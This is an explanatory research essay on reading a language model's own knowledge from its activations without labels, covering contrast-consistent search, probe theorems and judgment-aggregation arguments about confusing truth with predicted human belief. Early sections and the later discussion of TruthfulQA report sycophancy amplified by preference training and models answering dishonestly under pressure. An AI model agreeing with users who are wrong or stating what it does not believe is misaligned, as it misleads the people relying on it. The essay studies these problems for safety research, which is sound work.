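# Separating a model's own knowledge from its prediction of human belief

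## Background: reading what a model knows without labels

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers produce one by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts a very large body of human writing well. This takes a great deal of information about the world and about people, including what they get wrong. AI safety researchers would like to read a model's own best estimate of whether a statement is true directly from its internal computations, even where no person can supply the answer. But the same model may also contain a prediction of whether a person would judge the statement true. The two estimates agree on most questions but differ where people are mistaken or ignorant, which is where the model's own estimate would be most useful.

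### Why the output is not enough

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly standard sequence of training that most current models go through. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in arbitrary text. Developers then fine-tune it on curated pairs of instructions and responses. Next comes preference training, in which people compare responses and the developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. Some developers also reward correct answers that a program can check, but most questions can't be checked this way.

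Human error can get through at either end of this sequence. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, pointed out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their mistakes, while a model trained to earn high ratings may make mistakes that the raters cannot detect. Take the popular belief that a polygraph accurately detects lies. It is a myth, and a model trained on internet text has probably met both the myth and its refutations, as *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) observes. Either one can be the likeliest continuation, depending on whose text the model is continuing. (The title gives the result: people fell for the myths more than the models did.)

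Training on human ratings can also strengthen sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this can happen. If people tend to prefer responses that match their premises, a reward model (a second network that learns to predict those preferences) learns to score agreement highly, and training the language model to get high scores makes it agree more.

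Most of the problem probably starts before preference training, though. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models on three benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training, and preference training raised the score in only four. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that two behaviours arise at different stages. Before fine-tuning, models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user objected. But every model they tested that had only been pre-trained deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. So using a pre-trained model without further training does not get rid of deference to what people say.

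### Truthful and honest answers

An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that believes the Great Wall of China's purpose was mainly symbolic. The model is honest but wrong if it says so, and truthful but dishonest if it answers "defence" because the user seems to want that answer.

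*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the same distinction, and adds that honesty has no operational definition where researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a system assesses as true. Ren and colleagues define honesty using only a model's answers. They ask about a fact several times in neutral terms, count a consistent answer as the model's belief, and then ask again under pressure to lie. Across 27 models, accuracy correlated strongly with the computing power used for training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as computing power increased (−0.60).

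The neutral-question test works for catching lies under pressure. But suppose a model repeats a common misconception whenever it is asked, even without pressure, while its internal computations contain a better estimate. Under the test, the misconception counts as the model's belief. Here, belief means the better estimate, whatever the model outputs, so finding it requires examining the model's internal computations.

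### Activations, features and probes

As a network processes a text, each successive layer computes a long list of numbers for every word or word fragment. These numbers are the network's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a film review is favourable.

To find out whether the activations carry a given property, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and outputs a guess about that one property. The usual choice is a linear probe, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes as

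$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property the probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can read it as a probability. Geometrically, the weights pick out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction an input lies.

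An ordinary probe needs labels. A researcher runs sentences with known answers through the model, adjusts the probe's weights until its guesses match those answers, and tests it on new sentences. High accuracy shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Truth labels come from people. A probe that scores 99% on statements people can check may have found the model's estimate of what is true or the model's estimate of what people think is true, since either would score about the same on those statements. The two estimates differ on statements that people cannot check, but researchers have no labels for scoring the probe on those.

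Human labels can also look reliable when they are inaccurate. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task on which pre-trained models do far better than people. The human labels for it were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate. A method that used no labels reached 80%, as good as training on the correct answers, while prompting the model with the human labels was less accurate. The experimenters could measure these accuracies because they had an answer key, which nobody has for an open scientific question.

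*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises the more basic difficulty that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what the labeller knows or thinks the model knows. Researchers call the general problem of finding out what a model knows eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

### Contrast-consistent search

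Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe without labels. It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few features inside a model other than truth to have this logical structure, so a search for a direction that has it might find the one that represents truth.

The method turns each yes-or-no question in a list into a contrast pair. For "Are cats mammals?", the pair is $x^+$ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and $x^-$ = "Are cats mammals? No". Nobody marks which answer is correct. The researcher runs both texts through the model and records the activations, usually at the last word.

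One of the two texts ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and only one of them is true. To keep the probe from just learning the final word, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. This removes the final word's average effect on the activations.

The subtraction works best when the correct answers are evenly split between yes and no. If the right answer to every question were yes, every "Yes" text would be true, and subtracting the average would remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word. All the 2022 experiments used balanced data. A 2023 post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, reported that imbalance can make the method fail. This weakens the claim that the method uses no labels, because balancing the data requires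 knowing the answers.

Next comes training. The probe outputs $p(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 for each text, and training adjusts its weights to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\left(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\right)^2$$

The left-hand term is the consistency term. It is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. Alone it has a useless solution, which is to answer 0.5 to everything. The right-hand term, the confidence term, penalises this by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero. It also has a useless solution of its own (answer 0 to everything), which the consistency term rules out. Some values for a single pair:

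| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After training, $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ both estimate the probability that the answer is yes. They may not agree exactly, so CCS averages them. In the third row of the table, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.8, so the average is 0.85 and the predicted answer is yes.

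As the last two rows show, a probe that gives 1 to every true statement and 0 to every false one has zero loss, and so does a probe that does the reverse. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored better on the test data, which requires labels and means that the method can never score below 50%. They also sketched a way to identify the true group without labels, but did not use it in their evaluation. Joining two statements from opposite groups with "and" produces a false statement, because one of the two is false. Whichever group the combined statement falls into must therefore be the false one.

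The confidence term does more than block the 0.5 solution. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed each term in turn, using Llama 2. On film reviews, the full method was 87% accurate. Accuracy averaged 81% without the consistency term, and about 60% without the confidence term, even when they ruled out the 0.5 solution by other means. Their explanation is that pushing probabilities to the extremes draws the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that contrast pairs are built so that the intended feature is often one of those directions. This is a problem for the original argument, which attributed the method's success to the logical structure of truth.

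### The 2022 result

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models, all small by current standards, and ten datasets covering sentiment, topic classification, inference, reading comprehension and common sense. They compared it with zero-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers correctly when asked directly with no worked examples. CCS averaged 71.2% and zero-shot 67.2%, excluding one model, T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS accuracy varied about half as much as zero-shot accuracy when the wording of the prompt changed.

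Another test bears on the difference between what a model outputs and what it represents. The researchers put a string of absurdly wrong answers before each question, hoping the models would imitate them. Most of the models were unaffected. In UnifiedQA, the only model clearly affected, zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But a string of correct answers had much the same effect, so the drop is not clear evidence that the model represented the right answers while imitating wrong ones. The researchers allow that the prefix may simply have been unlike anything in the model's training.

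Simpler methods do nearly as well as CCS. One takes the difference between the activations of the two texts in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions into two clusters along it. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy in the 2022 experiments. Farquhar and colleagues later found that it and CCS gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. But when Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer, the simpler method dropped to near chance on three datasets where CCS stayed above 90%.

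All ten datasets consisted of questions that people can answer, because scoring the probes required labels. On such questions, a probe that had found the model's prediction of human judgement would have scored about as well as one that had found the model's own estimate of the truth. The loss doesn't favour either one, and Farquhar and colleagues later proved that a probe can reach the minimum loss while tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions.

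## Why consistency cannot tell truth from human belief

If a probe can minimise the CCS loss while tracking any yes-or-no property, low loss is no evidence that it has found the truth. This matters little for most properties, which agree with the truth too rarely to be mistaken for it, but it matters for human belief because people's beliefs are often true.

### Four quantities for one question

Take a yes-or-no question $q$. Any claim about "what the model thinks" could refer to several things, so it helps to give each a symbol:

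- $t(q)$ is the truth: 1 if the right answer is yes, 0 if it is no.
- $m(q)$ is the model's own credence, meaning its best estimate of the probability that the answer is yes.
- $h(q)$ is the model's prediction of human belief: its estimate of the probability that a person would answer yes.
- $o(q)$ is the output: the probability that the model gives to "Yes" rather than "No" as the next word, after a particular prompt.

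Because $h(q)$ is a prediction of what people believe, it can be wrong. The output $o(q)$ depends on whose text the model is continuing, so it may be close to either $h(q)$ or $m(q)$.

The model's own credence is the hardest of these to define, and researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. Farquhar and colleagues set that dispute aside. They argue that something in a model's weights leads it to make consistently successful predictions, and they want to access it. Burns and colleagues add that a model must be able to judge a statement and must actually do so while reading it. They say it isn't clear when this happens, so for some questions $m(q)$ may not exist.

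Here are four cases, with invented numbers:

| Case | Question | $t$ | $m$ | $h$ | $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People are right | Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| People share a misconception | Do polygraphs accurately detect lies? | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| People have no idea | Does this new protein bind to that receptor? | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| The model is wrong | Does this folk remedy ease a cough? | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

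The cat example doesn't distinguish the quantities. On polygraphs, a probe that reads $h$ gives a confident wrong answer, and on the protein it gives no answer. In the last case, the remedy works, but the model was trained on so many debunked remedies that it assigns this one a low credence, while predicting that most people believe in it. A probe that reads $m$ perfectly therefore gets this question wrong, while one that reads $h$ gets it right. So accuracy is an imperfect measure of whether a probe has found the model's own credence, even for a researcher who has every answer.

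Much of the evidence in the 2022 paper shows only that the probe and the model's output differ. In one test, Burns and colleagues used a version of the model DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words. They put the answer in the middle of the text, so that the output at the last word should have carried little information about it. On Amazon reviews, the outputs were right 71.6% of the time and CCS 93.7%. The probe was therefore reading something other than the output, but it could still have been reading $h$, the prediction of human belief.

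Burns et al. also trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. They suggested that models may have one representation of truth that serves many tasks. But a general representation of what people would say should transfer to other datasets about as well.

### The argument, premise by premise

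Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, wrote in a December 2022 post accompanying it that a model trained to predict human text would presumably also represent what a human would say, and that CCS might just find that representation. The paper had not shown that anyone could separate the model's own belief from what a human would say, in current models or future ones. Burns guessed that the language models of the time represented only something close to what a human would call true, and that a separate feature for the model's own belief would appear in superhuman models. If he was right, the 2022 accuracies measured how well CCS finds $h$.

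The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The search accepts any feature that meets its constraints.
2. The beliefs of a coherent person meet those constraints.
3. A model that predicts human text well represents such beliefs.
4. So the search may return a person's beliefs instead of the model's own.

Premise 1 holds by construction. The CCS loss takes two numbers for each question and compares them with each other, never with the world.

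Premise 2 is nearly as safe for negation, because somebody who thinks polygraphs work will also reject the claim that they don't. Even very inaccurate judgements can be consistent. The human labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, for example, were very inaccurate but never ranked both A above B and B above A. The premise is weaker for the confidence term, which penalises $h(q)$ where people have no idea, because $h(q)$ is then about 0.5. Burns proposed to exploit this penalty by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer.

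Premise 3 is an empirical claim about models. Farquhar and colleagues support it by arguing that representing what different political groups, cultures, famous people and followers of various superstitions believe helps a model predict text on the internet. Burns expected fewer such features, because a model might routinely work out whether a statement is true and whether a person would think so, but would have little use for working out what Bill Gates would think unless the prompt called for it. The two sides disagree about how many rivals the truth has, which matters a great deal for any plan to list them all and pick one. The argument above needs only one rival, and both expect at least one.

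The conclusion includes the word "may" because the premises favour neither human belief nor the model's own credence, so the choice between them depends on something other than the constraints.

### Ten questions, two probes, one loss

Suppose that a researcher trains on ten questions, and that the model and the people it has read about are confident on all of them. People are right about eight. They wrongly think that polygraphs accurately detect lies, and they wrongly think that goldfish can't remember anything for months. One probe reads the model's own credence, which is correct on all ten. Another reads the model's prediction of human belief. Each probe gives 0.95 to whichever text it treats as true and 0.05 to the other:

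| Questions | Own-credence probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ | Human-belief probe: $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary questions (answer: yes) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Four ordinary questions (answer: no) | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Do polygraphs accurately detect lies? (no) | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.05 |
| Can goldfish remember things for months? (yes) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |

The two numbers in every cell sum to one, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller number is always 0.05, so the confidence term is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Both probes therefore have an average loss of 0.0025, although one is 100% accurate and the other 80%. Balancing the data doesn't distinguish them, since each probe answers yes to five questions and no to five. There are 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each has a probe with this same loss.

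Real probes would be more confident on some questions than others, so their losses would differ a little. This difference depends on confidence, not directly on correctness. Suppose the training data contains enough support for both sides of the two disputed questions that the model gives the correct answers a probability of only 0.8, but it still predicts that people will be confident. The own-credence probe loses 0.04 on each of those questions, which raises its average loss to 0.01. The human-belief probe's average stays at 0.0025. CCS would select the human-belief probe because the model predicts more confidence in people's wrong answers than it has in the correct ones.

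### What the theorems establish

Farquhar and colleagues proved the general version. Let $f$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. Their Theorem 1 concerns the probe with $p(x^+) = f(q)$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - f(q)$. Putting these values into the two terms of the loss gives

$$\left[f(q) - \left(1 - (1 - f(q))\right)\right]^2 = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(f(q),\, 1 - f(q)\right)^2 = 0.$$

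The confidence term is zero because either $f(q)$ or $1 - f(q)$ is zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its averaged prediction for each question is exactly $f(q)$. The rule $f$ could be the truth, the model's prediction of people's verdict, or whether the question has an odd number of letters.

A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, because the function that maps its sum into that range only approaches the ends. Theorem 2 covers this case by constructing a new probe from any existing probe and any target rule $g$. Where the original probe's answer agrees with $g$, the new probe keeps the same two outputs. Where it disagrees, the new probe replaces each output with one minus itself. The new probe's answers match $g$ on every question, and its loss is the same as the original's.

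For this theorem, Farquhar and colleagues had to repair a quirk in the loss. The 2022 confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but ignores outputs near 1, so that a probe forced to give one constant answer does best at 0.4 instead of somewhere symmetric around 0.5. They replaced the term with

$$\min\left(p(x^+),\; p(x^-),\; 1 - p(x^+),\; 1 - p(x^-)\right)^2.$$

The transformation turns a pair of outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 in both cases. The original confidence term drops from 0.04 to 0.01, while the symmetric one stays at 0.01. The conclusion holds even without the symmetric term, because swapping the two outputs to 0.2 and 0.9 also reverses the answer and leaves the original 2022 loss unchanged.

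Both theorems show only that such probes exist as functions. As Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly, the theorems don't show that a linear probe on a model's activations can compute a given rule, or that training would arrive at it. The probe a researcher gets depends on inductive biases, the tendencies that make a search settle on some solutions rather than others, and these could vary with the prompt, the training procedure and the model.

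This makes most of the 1,024 answer patterns harmless. A linear probe with enough weights can fit almost any labelling of a small training set, but an arbitrary labelling won't carry over to new questions. A property is a serious rival to truth only if the model represents it prominently. Human belief probably meets this condition, but having an odd number of letters probably doesn't.

An experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows how much a concept's prominence in the model matters. The paper's method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The researchers made up a rule for judging poems, in which any poem that mentions the sun is better than one that doesn't. This rule is as consistent as any other, but the method failed to find it because mentioning the sun has nothing to do with what the model treats as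 quality in a poem.

The worry about human belief is the opposite one, that a wrong rule is easy to find. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) list human beliefs among the features that may be more salient to a model than truth. None of the methods they tested worked reliably on datasets that contained other salient features competing with truth. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found probes that followed a fictional character's opinion.

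### Whether more logic would help

CCS uses only the logic of negation. Burns and colleagues mention adding further consistency constraints as a straightforward improvement. Many are possible, such as requiring that a probe never give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.

Farquhar and colleagues expect richer constraints to eliminate trivial distractors, such as a random word at the end of the text, but not the beliefs of other agents, which would satisfy the new constraints too. An example from *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) helps explain why. A committee considers whether greenhouse gases exceed some threshold, whether exceeding it causes ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. Logic excludes only one of the eight combinations of answers, the one in which the gases exceed the threshold and this causes ice-free summers, yet the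 summers are not ice-free. The other seven are logically possible, so a person can be certain of a false one and still be consistent. A feature that represents that person's beliefs would be consistent too.

The conjunction trick that Burns and colleagues sketched for telling the "true" group of statements from the "false" one has the same limitation. Applied to a coherent person's beliefs, it identifies the statements that person thinks are true, whether or not they are.

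All this assumes that the feature describes one coherent person. But a language model learns from millions of people who disagree, so its prediction of what "a person" would say has to combine their views. Whether extra logic can expose the prediction depends on how the model combines them. The answers below are inferred from known theorems about groups of people, not from experiments on language models.

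**Averages.** The model might predict people's average credence. Dietrich and List call this linear pooling. Each person $i$ has a probability function $P_i$ and a weight $w_i$, the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the pooled probability of a statement $A$ is

$$P(A) = w_1 P_1(A) + \dots + w_n P_n(A).$$

If three experts give a temperature rise probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, their pooled probability with equal weights is 0.5. The weighted average $P$ of people's probabilities $P_i$ is a probability function if it gives 1 to whatever is certain and adds up over mutually exclusive statements. It gives 1 to certainties because each person does and the weights sum to one. If $A$ and $B$ are mutually exclusive, then $P_i(A \text{ or } B) = P_i(A) + P_i(B)$ for every person, so the weighted averages add up too. The other laws of probability follow from these two, so an average of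 coherent credences passes every test based on those laws, even if everyone in the average shares the same misconception.

Averaging people's credences may make unrelated myths look connected. Suppose that half the population gives a credence of 0.9 to each of two unrelated myths, the other half gives 0.1 to each, and everyone treats the two as independent. The average credence is 0.5 for each myth and 0.41 for both together, where independence would require 0.25. Dietrich and List report that linear pooling fails to preserve independence except in degenerate cases, such as giving one person all the weight. But the averaged credences still obey the laws of probability, and a model that was unsure whether to trust one of its textbooks would show the same pattern in its own credences.

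Averages can become incoherent if the weights change with the subject, as Dietrich and List also point out. That might happen if a model predicted doctors' opinions on medicine and lawyers' opinions on law. A logical test could then detect the incoherence, mainly in statements that combine the two subjects.

The model might instead predict the verdict of most people, and in this case checking for logical consistency can be more useful. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) gives the example of three judges in a contract case. Statement A is that the contract forbade a certain action, and statement B is that the defendant did it. The defendant is liable exactly when both are true.

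| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can accept A, accept B and reject "A and B" even when every judge is consistent. According to List, majority judgments can be inconsistent in this way only where there are at least three statements that cannot all be true together, but could be if any one were dropped. Here the three are A, B and the denial of "A and B". The only logical test CCS applies is between a statement and its negation, which are only two statements, so a majority always passes it, leaving aside ties. A test that includes "and" can sometimes detect inconsistency in a majority's judgments.

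Other ways of counting votes have similar problems. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves that when a group judges linked statements such as these, no rule can accept every combination of consistent individual views, always return a complete and consistent set of verdicts, count everybody equally, and settle each statement by the same criterion from people's views on that statement alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a related result that doesn't require counting people equally but does require the rule to respect unanimous verdicts. The only option left is then to copy one person, whose beliefs, if consistent, pass every logical test.

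This helps less in identifying the human-belief feature than it seems to, because majorities contradict themselves only where opinion is divided. If more than three-quarters of people accept A and more than three-quarters accept B, fewer than half can reject either one, so a majority accepts both. The most widely shared misconceptions are therefore the hardest to detect by combining them in pairs. List also shows that a majority is consistent whenever people can be lined up so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. The majority then agrees with the person in the middle. People who differed only in gullibility could be lined up this way.

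Two-thirds of the judges accept A, two-thirds accept B and one-third accept both. These shares are coherent as probabilities and become inconsistent only when rounded to yes or no. The confidence term in CCS pushes a probe towards such rounding, so combining it with a constraint on "and" might penalise a feature that tracks divided opinion. But it would also penalise a model's own uncertainty. A model with a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent statements has a credence of 0.49 in both together, and these credences also round to yes, yes and no.

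Real people's logical errors offer a better way to distinguish human belief from truth, since they show up without any rounding. Many people who read about a woman who was an outspoken student activist say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. A model that predicts such answers accurately will sometimes give "A and B" a higher probability than A, which coherent credences never do. CCS looks for a single direction that works for all questions, so a penalty for this error on the bank teller question could also steer the search away from human belief about polygraphs.

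That would work only if the model did not also represent a coherent version of human belief. Believing in polygraphs is a factual mistake that someone can make while reasoning flawlessly. If the model also represents how a careful but misinformed person would answer, the search can find that feature, misconceptions included. The model's own credences may not be coherent, since training to predict the next word doesn't require them to be. If they break the rule about "and" as often as people do, the constraint favours neither feature.

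## Whether models hold both, and which one the methods find

Whether a label-free search returns the model's own knowledge or human belief depends on what the model represents, so logic alone doesn't determine the result. The search can succeed only if the model has a feature for what is true, and it can confuse the two only if the model has a feature for what people believe. Researchers have looked for both features and tested which one existing methods return when there are several candidates.

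### Features for what people believe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested whether Mistral-7B, a small open model, separates a character's beliefs from the facts, using stories in which the character is sometimes mistaken. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Each story ended with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained some linear probes to detect whether the statement was true in the story, and others to detect whether the character would believe it.

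Zhu and colleagues probed each attention head, a component that carries information between words. The probes recovered the true state from many heads. On the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both. The model made poor use of this information. When asked what a character believed, it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change and only 33% of the time if not. They then shifted the activations along a direction that the probes associated with a character wrongly believing the statement. This raised accuracy from 33% to 66% when the character had not seen the change, but lowered it from 95% to 85% when the character had.

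A model can work out what Noor believes from the story itself, but predicting what people think about polygraphs takes knowledge of people in general. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma, 2026) came closer to testing for such general knowledge. It used multiple-choice maths questions in which many wrong options are labelled with the misconception behind them. One question asks students to solve $2n + 3 \leq 3n - 7$, and the label on the wrong option $2 \leq n$ is that the student "uses the same operation rather than the inverse".

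On 565 wrong options covering 23 misconceptions, linear probes picked the right misconception 41% to 47% of the time, depending on the model. Always guessing the most common one would be right 9.6% of the time. The six models were small, and the test questions came from topics absent from the probes' training data.

The probes did nearly as well (40% to 45%) when the model had read the question but none of the options, as one would expect if models anticipate likely errors as they read. But Kavuri and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may just detect the kind of question, since a question about equations invites mistakes about equations. They did rule out the simpler explanation that the activations already revealed the correct answer. From the question alone, a probe picked the correct letter 26% to 29% of the time, where chance is 25%.

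The dataset doesn't record how many students choose each wrong option, so the researchers couldn't test whether models represent how common an error is. How common an error is would be closer to what $h(q)$, the model's prediction of human belief, stands for. So there is good evidence that models represent particular people's beliefs and typical human errors, but only indirect evidence that they have a general feature for what a person would say.

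### How a feature for truth could arise

A model could know a great deal without having any feature for whether a given sentence is true. Burns raised this worry in 2022, using the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level but whose concepts have no connection to language. A language model might likewise understand chemistry better than any chemist but never work out whether "this compound is toxic" is true while reading it, so there would be no truth feature for a probe to find.

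Burns expected this problem to be solvable, because judging whether a text is true helps predict how it continues. If a prompt lists very hard questions with correct answers, a good predictor should expect the next answer to be correct too, which requires it to detect that the earlier answers were correct. If a model didn't do this by default, developers could write prompts that make it plausible that the author is truthful and superhuman. Burns also thought it should be much easier to get a model to consider whether a statement is true than to get it to output the answer.

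Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a version of this idea in a toy model. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Each training text consists of a subject and an attribute, followed by a second subject and attribute (for instance, "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British"). With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

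Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct attributes but ignores whether the first one in the text was correct. The best it can do is give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. If it checks the first attribute, it can be almost certain of the second in true texts and spread its bets in false ones. When there are many possible attributes, checking reduces the average loss on the second attribute by

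$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, which is the model's initial uncertainty about which kind of text it is reading. The saving is a full bit if half the texts are true, and only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Even the small benefit was enough for a one-layer network trained on 99% true texts to learn a linear direction separating true from false texts. Memorisation took fewer than 1,000 batches, and the direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500. The network computes it by comparing the attribute it predicted with the one in the text. If they match, their contributions to the activations partly cancel, and a later rescaling step turns this cancellation into a more confident prediction.

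Ravfogel and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in Llama 3 8B. A linear classifier separated true statements from altered ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. When false sentences came before a fact, the correct word was about 4.5 times less likely than when true ones did, and adding the truth direction to the activations tended to raise its probability again. Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "false" about twice as often as chance would predict, but these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is right.

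The toy model defines a subject's "true" attribute as the one that appears with it most often in the training data. If most texts say that polygraphs work, the same process would produce a feature that marks "polygraphs work" as true. This explains well how a truth-like feature could arise, but that feature is probably closer to human belief than to the model's own knowledge. To track the truth more closely, a model would have to learn that some sources are more reliable than others even when they are outnumbered, but the toy setting has no sources.

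### Whether the activations hold more than the output

Probes are useful only if they reveal something that the model's output doesn't. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They measured how well various scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

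| Model | Asking the model if the answer is true | Semantic entropy | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

On three ordinary question sets, asking Qwen2-7B directly (AUC 0.93 to 0.95) worked about as well as a simple classifier on its activations (0.91 to 0.97). So for Qwen2-7B, the classifier was clearly better only on misconceptions, where the model's own knowledge and its prediction of human belief should differ.

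Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found an advantage on other questions too, in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took fifty labelled questions, averaged the difference in activations between correct and wrong answers, and chose whichever candidate answer lay furthest along the resulting direction. On TruthfulQA this was 38 to 52 percentage points more accurate than choosing the answer the model gave the highest probability, and it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 28.7% to 80.4%. On science questions the gain was 10 to 32 points. The advantage disappeared when a model wrote its own answers. On trivia questions, using the direction to choose among five answers the model had written gave 35.3% accuracy, against 36.0% for taking the model's most probable word at each step. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, since the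 direction came from short, tidy answers and the model's own were longer and more varied.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that it matters a lot how one reads a model's output. When asked whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, said yes to every one, though only half did. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, but the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" separated them almost as well, at 0.89, so the knowledge was less hidden than the model's answers suggested. The score for "yes" was always higher than the score for "no", and moving the cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

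A misplaced cut-off can't explain the TruthfulQA results, though, because the AUC doesn't depend on it. Information in the activations distinguishes correct answers from popular wrong ones better than the output does. One possible explanation is that the models say what people believe but internally know better.

A probe could also score well on TruthfulQA by detecting what people believe and giving it a low score, since the wrong answers are mostly popular beliefs. Training with labels would reward this. CCS could benefit too if the experimenters use labels to choose its sign, as Burns and colleagues did. A probe that followed popular belief would score below 50%, so they would reverse its answers.

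Testing a probe on other questions is a partial check, because a probe that reads the model's own knowledge should also work on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues found that probes trained only on TruthfulQA mostly didn't. Across eight models, their average AUC on three other datasets ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. This is poor for a truth probe, but a probe that reversed human belief should have scored far below 0.5, so neither explanation fits well. Training on several datasets together raised the AUC on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five larger models, but a human-belief probe would also do well there because the held-out questions were ordinary ones.

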